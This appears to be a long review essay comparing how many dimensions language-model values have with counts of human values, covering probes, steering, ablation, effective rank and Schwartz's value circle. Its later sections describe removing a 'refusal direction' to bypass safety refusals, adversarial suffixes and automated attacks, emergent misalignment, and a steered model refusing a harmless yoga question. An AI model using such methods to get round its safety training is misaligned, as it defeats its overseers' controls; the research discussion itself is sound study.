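# How many dimensions language model values have, compared with human values

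## What counts as a dimension, in people and in models

Large language models are programs that learn to predict text by training on very large collections of writing. Developers train most of them further to act as assistants, which includes teaching them to decline requests that could cause harm. To find out what values such a model has, if it has any, some researchers examine the numbers it computes while it reads and writes, which is called interpretability research. Others give the model questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people.

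*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found one direction in the internal activity of each of 13 chat models that appeared to switch refusal on and off. Human values look more varied than this, as the psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022) distinguishes ten and arranges them in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite.

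The figures of one for models and ten for people count different things, so they can't establish that a model's values are cruder than a person's, although that may turn out to be true.

### Activations and directions

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, usually a few thousand. This list, called an activation, gives the coordinates of a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction is a line in this space along which some property of the text or the model's behaviour varies, such as how cheerful the text is.

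A property doesn't necessarily correspond to a direction. The linear representation hypothesis is that it does, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak form, in which some features of the text are approximately directions, from a strong form, in which all or nearly all of them are. A count of directions would be complete only if the strong form is true. Otherwise, it would miss anything the model stores in another way.

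An invented case shows how the basic methods work. Suppose that activations held three numbers instead of thousands, that neutral texts had an average activation of (0, 0, 0), and that texts expressing four of Schwartz's values had these averages:

- self-direction: (10, 1, 0)
- conformity: (10, −1, 0)
- power: (10, 0, 1)
- universalism: (10, 0, −1)

The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract the average activation on one set of texts from the average on another, which is called the difference in means. Self-direction minus neutral gives (10, 1, 0). Pooling all four sets before subtracting would give (10, 0, 0), a direction for "expresses some value or other". Each subtraction gives only one direction, however many ways the texts differ. Real texts also differ in unintended ways, and *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that these differences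 can contaminate the direction.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The weights (1, 0, 0) and a threshold of 5 separate the four value averages from the neutral one. The weights (1, 1, 0) also work, giving totals of 11, 9, 10 and 10 for the value averages and 0 for the neutral one. Each set of weights defines a different direction, so a successful probe may not have found the only direction that works, or the one the model uses. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes the stronger point that a probe can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the model's output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) likewise cautions against concluding too much from the mere presence of information in a network.

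Researchers test whether a direction has a causal role by steering or ablation. Steering adds the direction to a model's activations to see whether its behaviour changes. Adding (10, 0, 0) to a neutral text at (0, 2, 0) moves it to (10, 2, 0), among the texts that express values. Ablation removes the part of the activations that lies along the direction, to see what the model no longer does. If the direction is (10, 0, 0), the self-direction average becomes (0, 1, 0) and the conformity average becomes (0, −1, 0). The model has lost what the four values share but can still distinguish self-direction from conformity.

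A sparse autoencoder finds features without being given a named property. It is a network trained to rebuild each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. *Position* (2025) explains that the dictionary can have more entries than the activation has numbers, provided that only a few are active at once. For the invented model, the dictionary might hold five features in three dimensions, one for value talk in general and one for each value, with two active on any text. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses a smaller case, in which two features share a single dimension. When each feature is rarely present, a decoder that sets negative numbers to zero can recover both almost perfectly, while every linear decoder misses at least half the variance of each. The number of features a researcher can recover from one dimension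 therefore depends on the decoder.

### Components, factors and maps

With a set of directions in hand, the next step is usually to ask how many are really needed. Principal components are ordered axes, chosen so that each captures as much as possible of the variance that the axes before it left over. The effective rank is the number of components needed to reach a chosen share of the variance, such as 95%. As a formula, it is the smallest m for which

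(σ₁² + … + σₘ²) / (σ₁² + … + σₙ²) ≥ τ

where σₖ² measures the spread along component k, n is the number of components and τ is the chosen share.

In the invented case, the four directions have a total spread of 404 when measured from the neutral point, and 400 of it (99%) lies along the first axis. The effective rank is therefore 1, so by this measure the four values form a single dimension.

Subtracting the average of the four directions, (10, 0, 0), leaves (0, 1, 0), (0, −1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1). This step is called centring, and it removes the common component, which is the part all the directions share. Two axes now carry half the variance each, so the effective rank is 2. Centring also changes the similarities between the values, even though the model itself stays the same. Before centring, self-direction and conformity pointed almost the same way, with a cosine similarity of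 0.98 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle, −1 the opposite direction). Afterwards their similarity is −1, and the four values form a ring with the conflicting ones opposite each other.

Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, extracted one direction for each of 20 values and centred these directions, removing their common component, before comparing them with the value circle. Centring is right if the common component only reflects the fact that every text in one set talks about values and every text in the other does not, but it discards the main finding if that component is a general disposition that drives what the model does.

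The effective rank also depends on the threshold used to calculate it. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) reports that, at a threshold of 95%, a set of harmfulness probes had an effective rank of 1 at all but one of a model's layers. A further set of probes was trained on activations after the original directions were removed. Those probes did not have rank 1 at any layer at the 95% threshold, but they did at every layer when the threshold was 84%.

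Psychologists use similar tools. A factor is an unobserved variable that they infer from how answers to different questions vary together across respondents. If people who care about obeying rules also tend to care about keeping up customs, a single factor may explain both answers. Multidimensional scaling places similar items close together on a map, and values form the circle on such maps. Questionnaire answers also have a common component, because some respondents favour one end of the scale, or one label, whatever the question says. Centring each person's answers removes much of this response bias.

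Even human values can fairly be described as having ten, two or one dimensions. Schwartz names ten values, but arranges them in a circle with two axes: openness to change against conservation, and self-enhancement against self-transcendence. A value's position on that circle can be given by one number, an angle. *Logit-Based Losses Limit the Effectiveness of Feature Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also uses a circle to explain intrinsic dimension, the number of degrees of freedom that a set of points really has. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1, although it takes two dimensions to draw and can sit in a space of three.

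### Four things a count can measure

In questionnaire research, a dimension is usually a factor on which respondents differ. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 questionnaires designed for humans to 50 language models and looked for the components on which the models' scores varied. The largest accounted for 47.1% of the variance, and the next two for 12.0% and 6.8%. These figures describe only how the models differ from one another. If all 50 valued honesty to exactly the same degree, honesty would contribute nothing to the result, however much it shaped their answers.

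In psychology, the pattern of differences between people often does not resemble the pattern of changes within one person. *Ergodic Subspace Analysis* gives height and weight as an example where the two are similar, since taller people tend to be heavier and a growing child gains both together. In *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* (Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues, 2020), 101 young adults performed nine cognitive tasks on about 100 days each. A general factor of intelligence stood out in the differences between people, as it usually does, but it was much weaker in the day-to-day changes within each person, and the structure of those changes varied from one person to the next. The study measured abilities, so it isn't direct evidence about values, but it shows that a count of factors between respondents can't be treated as a count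 of parts within each one.

**Independent directions inside one model.** Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, used the model's embedding matrix, the table that holds its starting list of numbers for every token. They built 28 directions from pairs of opposites such as kind and cruel, and placed 301 words along each. Three components captured between 40 and 55% of the variance. Ratings of the same words by 1,750 people reduced to a similar three, which are roughly good or bad, strong or weak, and active or passive. The result deserves some weight because this is one of the few cases where researchers ran the same analysis on people and on models, and the large gap between them disappeared. But the three components leave about half the variance in the model unexplained, so they summarize the 28 scales without capturing every difference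 between the words.

These counts also depend on whether the estimator is built for flat shapes or curved ones. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) compares two estimates for the same parts of a model, the number of principal components that cover 99% of the variance and a nearest-neighbour estimate that allows for curvature. The two roughly agree in early layers but diverge in later ones, where the number of components keeps growing. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that a model may bend a concept with one degree of freedom through several dimensions because later layers can then compute more from it with linear operations.

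The choice of texts can reverse a comparison. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (2026) held the sample at 10,000 activations and varied only the number of different nouns in it, from one to 10,000. Differences in intrinsic dimension between word classes reversed once the paper controlled for that variety.

A dimension can mean an **independent way an intervention can change behaviour**. Suppose the later layers of the invented model used only the first of its three numbers. Steering along the other two would then change nothing, so the model would have only one dimension in this sense. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) shows that even two directions at right angles may not be independent, because later layers can mix what earlier ones kept apart. Kozlowski and colleagues found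 a more predictable kind of interference. When they moved a word along one scale, the model's judgements on other scales shifted in proportion to the cosine similarity between the directions, so making "winter" more beautiful also made it kinder.

The single refusal direction is a count in this sense. Arditi and colleagues rightly describe their result as an existence proof, because finding one direction that controls refusal doesn't rule out others.

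**The information needed to specify a value** is how much someone would have to write down to reproduce the judgements that the value leads to. A criminal court delivers one of two verdicts, but the law behind the verdict fills many volumes. Similarly, a low count of directions or levers does not limit this amount, because a model can do a lot of computation before it produces a single number.

The four counts measure different things, so one can't substitute for another, even in a very simple system. Take a spam filter that assigns a weight to each of 10,000 words, adds up the weights of the words in a message, and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. Inside the filter, one quantity, the total, separates spam from other messages, and raising or lowering it is enough to change the decision on a given message. Writing down the filter's standard takes 10,000 weights and a threshold.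 A psychologist who surveyed fifty identical copies would find no factors, because the copies never disagree. If each copy's owner had set a different threshold, the copies would differ in one respect, strictness.

### A value is not a behaviour

The comparison of one with ten has another problem that no choice of estimator can fix, because refusal is a behaviour and may not reflect a value. Schwartz describes values as desirable goals that motivate action, hold across situations, serve as standards for judging actions and people, and are ordered by importance. Most choices involve several values, and the trade-off among them guides what a person does. A model's refusal may serve a goal such as preventing harm, but it could equally come from a learned habit of apologising when certain topics come up.

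Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence that models have one direction for whether a request is harmful and another for refusing it. To separate the effects of the two directions, they took harmless requests and asked the model whether each could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". According to the team's online summary, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a model may refuse a request that it internally judges harmless, and the harmfulness direction may vary more across categories of risk than the refusal direction does. A reader commented there that "No" is an answer and not a refusal, which might undermine the claim that the refusal direction causes refusal, but granted that the test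 still serves its main purpose of telling the two directions apart. The team replied that the refusal direction may work rather shallowly, by eliciting the words models use to refuse, and left open whether models have a concept of declining at all. Arditi and colleagues are similarly cautious about the name "refusal direction", and allow that the one they found might represent "harm" or "danger".

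A psychologist who recorded only whether a person agreed to or refused a series of requests would have a measure with two outcomes, but would hardly conclude that the person had one value. A fair comparison would match a model's refusals with a person's refusals, and the ten human values with whatever researchers find when they look for many values in a model using comparable methods. Even then, two choices can affect the result. One is elicitation, meaning the prompts, formats and comparisons used to draw out the behaviour. The other is whether researchers study a base model, trained on text alone, or an instruction-tuned model, which is the same model after further training to act as an assistant.

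Researchers disagree about what the low counts mean. Some accept them and think that refusal and other safety behaviour run along one direction or a few. Others think refusal has several dimensions, which steering hides because a single strong push is enough to change the outcome. A third group thinks models carry many values, arranged much as they are in people, and that studies of refusal could not have found them. A low count could arise because the model's structure is simple, because the elicitation drew out only one contrast, or because the probing method could not have returned a larger number.

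## How many dimensions psychologists find in human values

The claim that human values have ten dimensions needs as much scrutiny as the claim that model values have one. Psychologists have published counts from two to thirty-six, and Schwartz's theory alone allows for two, four, ten or nineteen. Schwartz treats his four counts as different ways of dividing the same circle of values, so they don't contradict one another, but some have much better evidence than others.

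### Ten values in a circle

Schwartz set out the theory in *Universals in the content and structure of values* (1992), with data from 20 countries. He began with three requirements people everywhere have to meet: biological needs, coordination with others, and the survival and welfare of their groups. Each value is a type of goal that helps meet one or more of these requirements. Conformity, for example, comes from the need for group members to restrain impulses that might hurt others.

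The circle is also based on the assumption that pursuing one value affects the others. Someone who seeks personal success may get in the way of people who need help, so achievement tends to conflict with benevolence. Following inherited customs leaves less room for novelty, so tradition conflicts with stimulation. A single action can serve values that are next to each other on the circle.

The table follows the order of the circle, and its last column gives the nineteen narrower values that Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues later distinguished in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (2012).

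| Higher-order group | Value (1992) | Goal | Values in the 2012 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Excitement and novelty | Stimulation |
| Shared by openness to change and self-enhancement | Hedonism | Pleasure | Hedonism |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by social standards | Achievement |
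| Self-enhancement | Power | Control over people and resources | Dominance; resources |
| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability | Personal; societal; face |
| Conservation | Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking norms | Rules; interpersonal; humility |
| Conservation | Tradition | Keeping up customs | Tradition |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | Welfare of people close to oneself | Caring; dependability |
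| Self-transcendence | Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |

"Face" means protecting one's public image. It lies on the border between power and security, and humility lies on the border between conservation and self-transcendence. The table could therefore have grouped either value differently.

### What the maps show

Schwartz's first questionnaire, the Schwartz Value Survey, lists 56 items such as "social power" and "a varied life", each with a short explanation. Respondents rate how important each item is as a guiding principle in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance).

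In *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, Schwartz (1994) analysed answers from 25,863 people in 97 samples from 44 countries. Most samples were of teachers or university students. For each sample, he correlated the ratings of all 56 items and used multidimensional scaling to place the items on a two-dimensional map. He tried to draw boundaries around the items for each value. He accepted a region as evidence for a value if he had assigned at least 70% of its items to that value beforehand.

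All ten values had their own regions in only 29% of the samples. The most common result, in 39%, was that eight values had their own regions and the other two shared one. In 84% of the samples, every value either had its own region or shared one with a value next to it in the theory, as one would expect if the boundaries between neighbouring values are gradual. The two axes were more consistent across samples. Openness to change opposed conservation in 96 of the 97 samples, and self-enhancement opposed self-transcendence in 94.

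The exact order around the circle varied more. Schwartz counted how many swaps between neighbouring values would turn each observed order into the predicted one. Ten samples needed none, and the median was 1.7. All but one sample needed fewer swaps than chance would plausibly produce.

Drawing boundaries by eye gives researchers some freedom to find the regions they expect, but they can still use the method to reject a value. Schwartz considered spirituality as an eleventh value but dropped it because its items formed a region in only 42% of the samples, even under a looser criterion. In 19 samples, local researchers added values they thought were missing from the list. Nearly all of these fell into the region of an existing value. The exception was a group of four values about good citizenship, which formed a separate region among Polish teachers but not among Polish students.

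*Identifying culture-specifics in the content and structure of values* reports a similar test with 88 samples from 40 countries. In the average sample, about 16% of individual items did not fit the value they were meant to represent.

### Nineteen values and a stricter test

Two items can be close together on a map of values without measuring the same thing. Confirmatory factor analysis tests more directly whether they do. The researcher states in advance which items measure which factor, then calculates how well that arrangement reproduces the correlations in the data. One common measure of fit, the comparative fit index, has a maximum of 1, and researchers usually look for at least .90.

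The original ten values did less well in studies of this kind, which typically failed to separate some neighbouring pairs, such as power and achievement, according to *Toward refining the theory of basic human values* (2012). Schwartz proposed a 21-question version for the European Social Survey (2023) because surveys usually asked about religion, work and politics separately, giving only a piecemeal picture of people's values. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) acknowledge that this short version distinguishes only seven of the ten values.

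In 1992, Schwartz wrote that his "theory-based partitioning of the space" of values was "arbitrary." Twenty years later, he and his colleagues looked for distinct components within the ten values and wrote a new questionnaire with three questions for each of nineteen values. Each question describes what matters to a person, and respondents rate how similar that person is to themselves. This format is easier for people who have never put their own values into words.

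The team gave the questionnaire to 6,059 people in ten countries. Their factor analysis had nineteen correlated factors for the values, plus a common factor on which every question had the same weight, to account for any general tendency to agree. The model's fit was inadequate at first, with a comparative fit index of .869 in the nine samples that used a six-point scale and .843 in the six that used an eleven-point scale. The team then dropped nine questions and moved another to a different value, which raised the index to .915 and .892. They chose these changes using the same data, so the improved fit is weaker evidence for the model than it would be in a new sample.

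The team also mapped the 48 remaining questions. At least 17 of the 19 values formed separate regions in 80% of the samples. The values mostly followed the predicted order, except that benevolence and universalism were swapped in all 15 samples. Starting the mapping program from the theoretical circle might have favoured that arrangement, but a standard starting point gave very similar results.

Schwartz and Cieciuch later provided the new data, from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups who answered a revised questionnaire in 32 language versions. They ran a separate factor analysis for each of the four higher-order groups of values. This tested whether neighbouring values can be told apart, which had been the weak point, but it didn't test all nineteen factors in one model. The self-transcendence values separated well in almost every cultural group, and the openness and conservation values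 did in more than 80%. The self-enhancement model passed all three tests of fit in only 22 of the 49 cultural groups, but it passed in all of them after the researchers adjusted it for those where it had failed. The fit was worse in countries with lower scores on the Human Development Index, where people distinguished less between achievement, dominance and wealth.

The different counts can also be levels of a single hierarchy. *A Hierarchical Structure of Basic Human Values* (Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues, 2014) used a three-level factor model that groups the nineteen values under the earlier, broader values, and those under the four higher-order groups.

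### Why ten values need only two axes

Suppose that a person's values depend on just two numbers. The first, x, is how far they lean towards openness to change and away from conservation. The second, y, is how far they lean towards self-transcendence and away from self-enhancement. Place ten values around a circle at equal intervals of 36°, and let θᵢ be the angle of value i. The person's rating of that value, measured from their own average, is

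x cos θᵢ + y sin θᵢ

Someone with x = 1 and y = 0 rates the value at 0° as 1, the two values next to it as 0.81, and the opposite value as −1.

If x and y are unrelated across people and each has a variance of 1, the similarity between values i and j (their covariance) is

cos(θᵢ − θⱼ)

The similarity is 1 for a value with itself, 0.81 for neighbours and −1 for opposites. The similarities form a table of ten rows and ten columns. We can use this table to calculate the variance along each principal component, called its eigenvalue. The eigenvalues add up to 10 because each of the ten values has a variance of 1.

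Only two of them are not zero. The formula for the similarity splits into two parts,

cos θᵢ cos θⱼ + sin θᵢ sin θⱼ

and each part contributes one component. The eigenvalue of the first is the sum of cos² θᵢ over the ten values, which is 5, and the eigenvalue of the second is the sum of sin² θᵢ, which is also 5. So ten values, no two of them the same, have exactly two components, and each holds half the variance. Nineteen equally spaced values would also have two, with eigenvalues of 9.5.

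This is why researchers can change the number of values without changing the number of axes. Schwartz and Cieciuch compare values to colours, which blend into one another around the colour circle. A painter can divide the same circle into six named colours or sixty.

Real values fit the circle less exactly. If nineteen values lay on a perfect circle in two dimensions, at least two of them would be within 19° of each other, however they were spaced, and would correlate at .94 or higher. In the factor analysis by Schwartz and colleagues, no two of the nineteen factors correlated above .80. Measurement error is unlikely to explain the gap, because correlations between factors already allow for it. The two-dimensional map therefore gets the order of the values roughly right but leaves out some of the differences between them.

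### Centring, and whether it creates the circle

People also differ in how highly they rate everything. In the example, this means adding a third number, a, to all ten of a person's ratings:

a + x cos θᵢ + y sin θᵢ

If a also has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to x and y, every entry in the table of similarities goes up by 1. A ten-by-ten table of ones has a single nonzero eigenvalue, 10, and its component gives equal weight to all ten values. That component is at right angles to the other two, so their eigenvalues stay at 5 each. The total variance is now 20, and the first component holds half of it.

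The effective rank of these ratings is 3 at a threshold of 95%, but only 1 at 50%. The similarity between opposite values has also risen from −1 to 0, so it no longer shows their conflict. Centring each person's ratings removes a and restores the two eigenvalues of 5.

Schwartz centres people's scores in this way for two reasons, which Borg and Bardi (2016) quote from his work in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?* First, people use rating scales differently. Second, trade-offs between values guide behaviour, so what matters is how important a value is compared with the person's other values. Someone who rates every value at 6, including power, has no more reason to put power first than someone who rates every value at 4.

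The common component is large in real data too. Borg and Bardi examined six samples, ranging from 69 British students to 54,673 adults in 29 European countries. The first principal component of the ten value scores explained between 27% and 46% of the variance, and people's scores on it correlated at .978 or higher with their average ratings. Centring human ratings is therefore nearly the same as removing the first principal component.

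Centring creates negative correlations, but if the ratings vary equally, it couldn't produce the circle by itself. A person's centred scores must add up to zero, so a high score on one value has to be balanced by low scores elsewhere. Ten unrelated ratings that vary equally would end up with correlations of about −.11 with each other. Because centring affects every pair by the same amount, it couldn't put power beside achievement and across from universalism.

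The circle also appears in maps made without centring. Schwartz and colleagues used uncentred answers for their maps, and Borg and Bardi found the circle in all six samples with both centred and uncentred answers. This is because, as in the example, adding *a* to two ratings leaves the difference between them unchanged, so a map built from distances between values is unaffected.

Centring the ratings makes human values appear to follow a circle more closely, though their basic arrangement doesn't depend on it. When Borg and Bardi forced the values onto a perfect circle, the misfit was smaller for centred ratings than for raw ones in every sample, falling from .101 to .045 in the largest. But when the program could place the values anywhere, the raw ratings fitted slightly better in all six samples.

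Psychologists disagree about whether the common component has any meaning. Schwartz attributes it to differences in how people use the rating scale. Borg and Bardi think it partly measures how much a person is guided by values, and they point to its links with well-being. In the European data, people's average rating of the values correlated .22 with having a sense of direction in life and .24 with feeling positive about oneself, but only .07 with attending religious services. These results fit Borg and Bardi's view, but a habit of choosing high answers could also produce them, since people reported their well-being on rating scales too.

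*Caveats of Non-Ipsatization of Basic Values* (Rudnev, 2020) reviews several readings of this component, including the view that it is just a nuisance to remove when turning ratings into preferences. *On the relative importance of personal values* (Bilsky, Gollan and colleagues) avoided the correction by having people compare values in pairs. Paired comparisons are a good test of the circle because nobody can rate everything highly, but for the same reason they can't show whether some people care more about all their values than others do.

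How people use rating scales may also hide a real dimension in some populations. Strack and Dobewall (2012), in *The Value Structure in Socioeconomically Less Developed European Countries*, analysed 98 national samples from 33 countries in the European Social Survey. They used the circle's diagonals as axes: personal against social focus, and growth against self-protection. They attributed between 12% (Belgium in 2006) and 32% (Turkey in 2008) of the variance to a general tendency to agree. The personal–social axis accounted for at least 10% in every sample. The growth–protection axis accounted for 22% in Austria in 2002 but only 2% in Turkey in 2008, and less than 5% in nine samples from Hungary, Romania, Slovakia, Turkey and Ukraine.

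The growth–protection axis was weaker in less developed countries, with a correlation of .76 between its variance and an index of development. Strack and Dobewall conclude that the circle flattens there into an ellipse, or even a single line. But the samples with the weakest growth–protection axis also tended to be the most inclined to agree with questionnaire items, so some of the flattening may come from how people answered. Schwartz and Cieciuch's results from a larger questionnaire show a similar but less dramatic pattern. The first axis of their map matched the overall pattern in all 49 groups, while the second, which runs roughly from growth to protection, matched it in 40. Turkey was among the nine groups where it did not.

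A large first component is therefore normal in human answers and not unique to language models, whose answers have their own response biases.

### Counts from other research

Before Schwartz, the standard questionnaire was Milton Rokeach's Value Survey. It asks people to rank 18 goals, such as equality and a comfortable life, and then 18 ways of behaving, such as being honest. Schwartz reports that Rokeach doubted a smaller number of factors could effectively replace these 36 values. Other psychologists, including Feather and Peay in 1975 and Charles Johnston in 1995, looked for such factors without consistent success.

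How Rokeach chose the values helps to explain this. He started with a much longer list and kept the values that differed most in meaning and correlated least with one another, which removed most of the overlap that a factor analysis could detect.

The circle may be another reason, because factor analysis works best when questions form separate clusters, and values spaced evenly around a circle have no gaps between them. In the worked example, the two eigenvalues are equal, so any pair of axes at right angles describes the data equally well. Small differences between samples could then rotate the axes, and researchers would give the resulting factors different names each time.

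A map doesn't have this problem, because turning it leaves the distances unchanged. *Toward a universal psychological structure of human values*, an early study by Schwartz and Wolfgang Bilsky, used Rokeach's 36 values but had people rate them. On maps of the answers from 455 people in Israel and 331 in Germany, the values fell into regions that matched the types of goal the researchers had specified in advance. So the list had an orderly structure, even though it had been hard to reduce to factors.

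Researchers use lexical studies to avoid depending on any theorist's list of values. They collect value words from a dictionary, ask people how important each one is to them, and look for factors in the answers. Toivo Aavik and Jüri Allik did this for Estonian in 2002 and found six factors, including benevolence, hedonism and conservatism. Similar studies in German, Dutch and Spanish have not all found the same number. The results depend on which words the researchers keep and when they stop extracting factors, so these studies are more useful for checking whether a theory leaves something out than for determining the number of dimensions.

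Moral foundations theory is narrower. It covers what people consider right and wrong, and leaves out hedonism and personal achievement. Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues originally proposed five foundations, which were care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. They later considered liberty as a sixth. Responses to their questionnaire fit five factors better than simpler arrangements, but the five also form two broad groups, one of care and fairness and the other of loyalty, authority and purity.

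In 2023 Mohammad Atari, Haidt and colleagues published a revised questionnaire, developed with data from 25 populations. They split fairness into equality, meaning equal treatment and outcomes, and proportionality, meaning rewards that match what people contribute. This gives six foundations, but not the same six as the list that includes liberty. The count went up, as it did when Schwartz moved from ten values to nineteen, because researchers wrote questions that could separate ideas that an earlier questionnaire had combined.

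Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used a very different method and found two dimensions in the World Values Survey. They averaged the answers within each country and then looked for factors in the averages. One dimension runs from traditional to secular-rational values and includes the importance of God, national pride and respect for authority. The other runs from survival to self-expression and includes trust in other people and tolerance of homosexuality. Together they account for more than 70% of the variance between countries on ten questions.

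That figure describes country averages, which leave out nearly all the differences among people in the same country. Answers to the same questions are much less closely related across individuals than across countries, and two countries with the same position on the map could contain very different mixtures of people. The two dimensions are useful for following cultural change and comparing societies, but they are weak evidence of how many values a person has.

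### Which count to use

The two axes of Schwartz's circle are the best-supported description of which values go together and which conflict. They appear in almost every sample he mapped, although the second may be weak in poorer countries. They seem to describe the values within one person as well as differences between people. Borg, Bardi and Schwartz tested this and concluded that an adult is very unlikely to give high importance to values on opposite sides of the circle.

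The four higher-order groups are the safest choice for measuring people's priorities. Schwartz and Cieciuch calculated how consistently people answered the questions for each group and each narrow value, on a scale where 1 means perfect consistency. All four higher-order groups scored above .70 in all 49 cultural groups. The nineteen narrow values averaged .70, and one of them, humility, averaged only .47.

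The narrower values explain particular opinions better. Schwartz and colleagues describe a study in Italy, Spain and Germany that found that people who valued the security of society were more likely to expect harm from immigration, while valuing their own safety made no difference. A single score for security would have hidden this. Similarly, in an Italian sample, age correlated .26 with valuing obedience to rules but only .12 with valuing not upsetting other people, although the original theory counts both as conformity.

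Ten is a compromise between these uses. There is good support for ten as a list of regions that people in many countries recognize, as long as neighbouring values can overlap, but much less for the idea that people have exactly ten separate values.

Finding two main components among ten value directions in a language model wouldn't show that the model has fewer values than a person, because that result would resemble the human circle. A failure to separate concerns that people separate, such as concern for social order and concern for one's own safety, would be better evidence of a simpler structure.

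People reproduce much of the same circular arrangement when they sort value words by similarity, without saying how important any of the values is. Knowing what the words mean may therefore be enough to produce a circle, whether or not the values influence behaviour.

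## The view that safety behaviour runs along one or a few directions

Several research groups have changed a model's safety behaviour by moving its activations along a single direction. Others have found that training a model to misbehave in one narrow way can make it misbehave in many other ways, which would be surprising if it stored honesty, respect for the law and care for users separately. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), an OpenAI study, cites results like these as evidence that a low-dimensional part of activation space can account for broad changes in behaviour.

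It takes four claims to get from there to the conclusion that a model's values are low-dimensional:

1. One direction can control a safety behaviour such as refusal.
2. No other direction in the model does the same job.
3. Different safety behaviours share a direction, or a few directions.
4. What is true of safety behaviour is also true of the model's values in general.

There is good evidence that one direction can control refusal in many open chat models, and fair evidence that different kinds of misbehaviour are linked. The evidence so far goes against the claim that there are no other directions, and researchers have hardly tested whether safety behaviour is a good guide to values in general. Even if all four claims were true, a value that acts through one direction could still take a lot of information to specify.

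### Refusal in 13 chat models

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 models from five families, including Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The models ranged from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Their developers had used two approaches to safety training, so the result doesn't depend on one company's method.

The team calculated the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. A model computes many activations for each instruction, so this gave many candidate directions. The team kept the one that most strongly controlled refusal and least affected other behaviour, then tested it on new instructions.

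The paper calls this direction "necessary" because ablating it sharply reduced refusals of 100 harmful requests, and "sufficient" because adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

The direction is not strictly necessary for refusal, because Llama-2 70B could still refuse without it. When the direction was removed but the model's standard safety instructions came before the request, only 4.4% of its answers counted as successful bypasses of refusal. The figure was much higher without those instructions, so this model's refusals depended heavily on the direction when the instructions were absent and very little when they were present.

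This direction is not strictly sufficient for refusal, because it needs all the later layers to turn it into an apology. Still, the size of the push supports the result. A big enough push in almost any direction will disrupt a model, but Arditi and colleagues added no more than the average difference in activations between harmful and harmless instructions.

They also found signs that the direction matters when nobody is steering the model. Adding certain strings of apparent nonsense to the end of a harmful request can get a model to comply. In Qwen 1.8B, one such string reduced the activations' similarity to the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left it high. This is only weak evidence, because it comes from a single string in the smallest of the 13 models.

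The direction was fairly specific to refusal. Removing it from the largest model in each family changed scores on three tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics by no more than 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. The team thinks this is because some of its questions, on topics such as conspiracies and stereotypes, are close to what models refuse to discuss.

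*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports a similar test. As before, removing a refusal direction made refusals rarer and adding it made them more common. On multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects, removing it barely changed the probability of the correct letter. The direction therefore seems to affect whether a model refuses, not what it knows. It was also less active when the model had to answer with a letter than when it refused an open question, though in Qwen3-8B the difference was close to zero.

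This strongly supports the claim that one direction can control refusal, but other directions can too. Wollschläger and colleagues have since found cones of directions that control refusal, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal.

### Fifty-five kinds of harm on one line

If a model uses one direction to refuse both scams and bomb-making, it presumably reduces very different dangers to a single quantity. The most direct evidence for such a quantity is that the harmfulness probes described earlier had an effective rank of 1 at all but one layer. Those probes come from *Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025), which mainly studied Llama 3.1 8B.

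The team used ten prompts for each of 55 kinds of harm, including racial hate, employment scams and weapons. For each kind, they trained a linear probe to distinguish its prompts from ten harmless ones. The probes averaged 90% accuracy on held-out data.

An effective rank of 1 at the 95% threshold means that the 55 directions almost coincide, so the probes for employment scams and racial hate, for example, are nearly the same. If the directions are equally long, their squared cosine similarity to the shared axis averages at least 0.95, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.97.

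Interventions gave similar results. Shah and colleagues tested the model on 100 harmful requests, and 89% of its answers were safe. Removing all 55 directions raised this to 91%, as did removing only the shared axis. Steering away from the harmful end of that axis had a much larger effect, and strong enough steering eliminated unsafe answers while slightly reducing general knowledge. Steering also cut the success rate of an automated attack from 94% to 50%. In Qwen2-7B, though, the same attack always succeeded, with or without steering.

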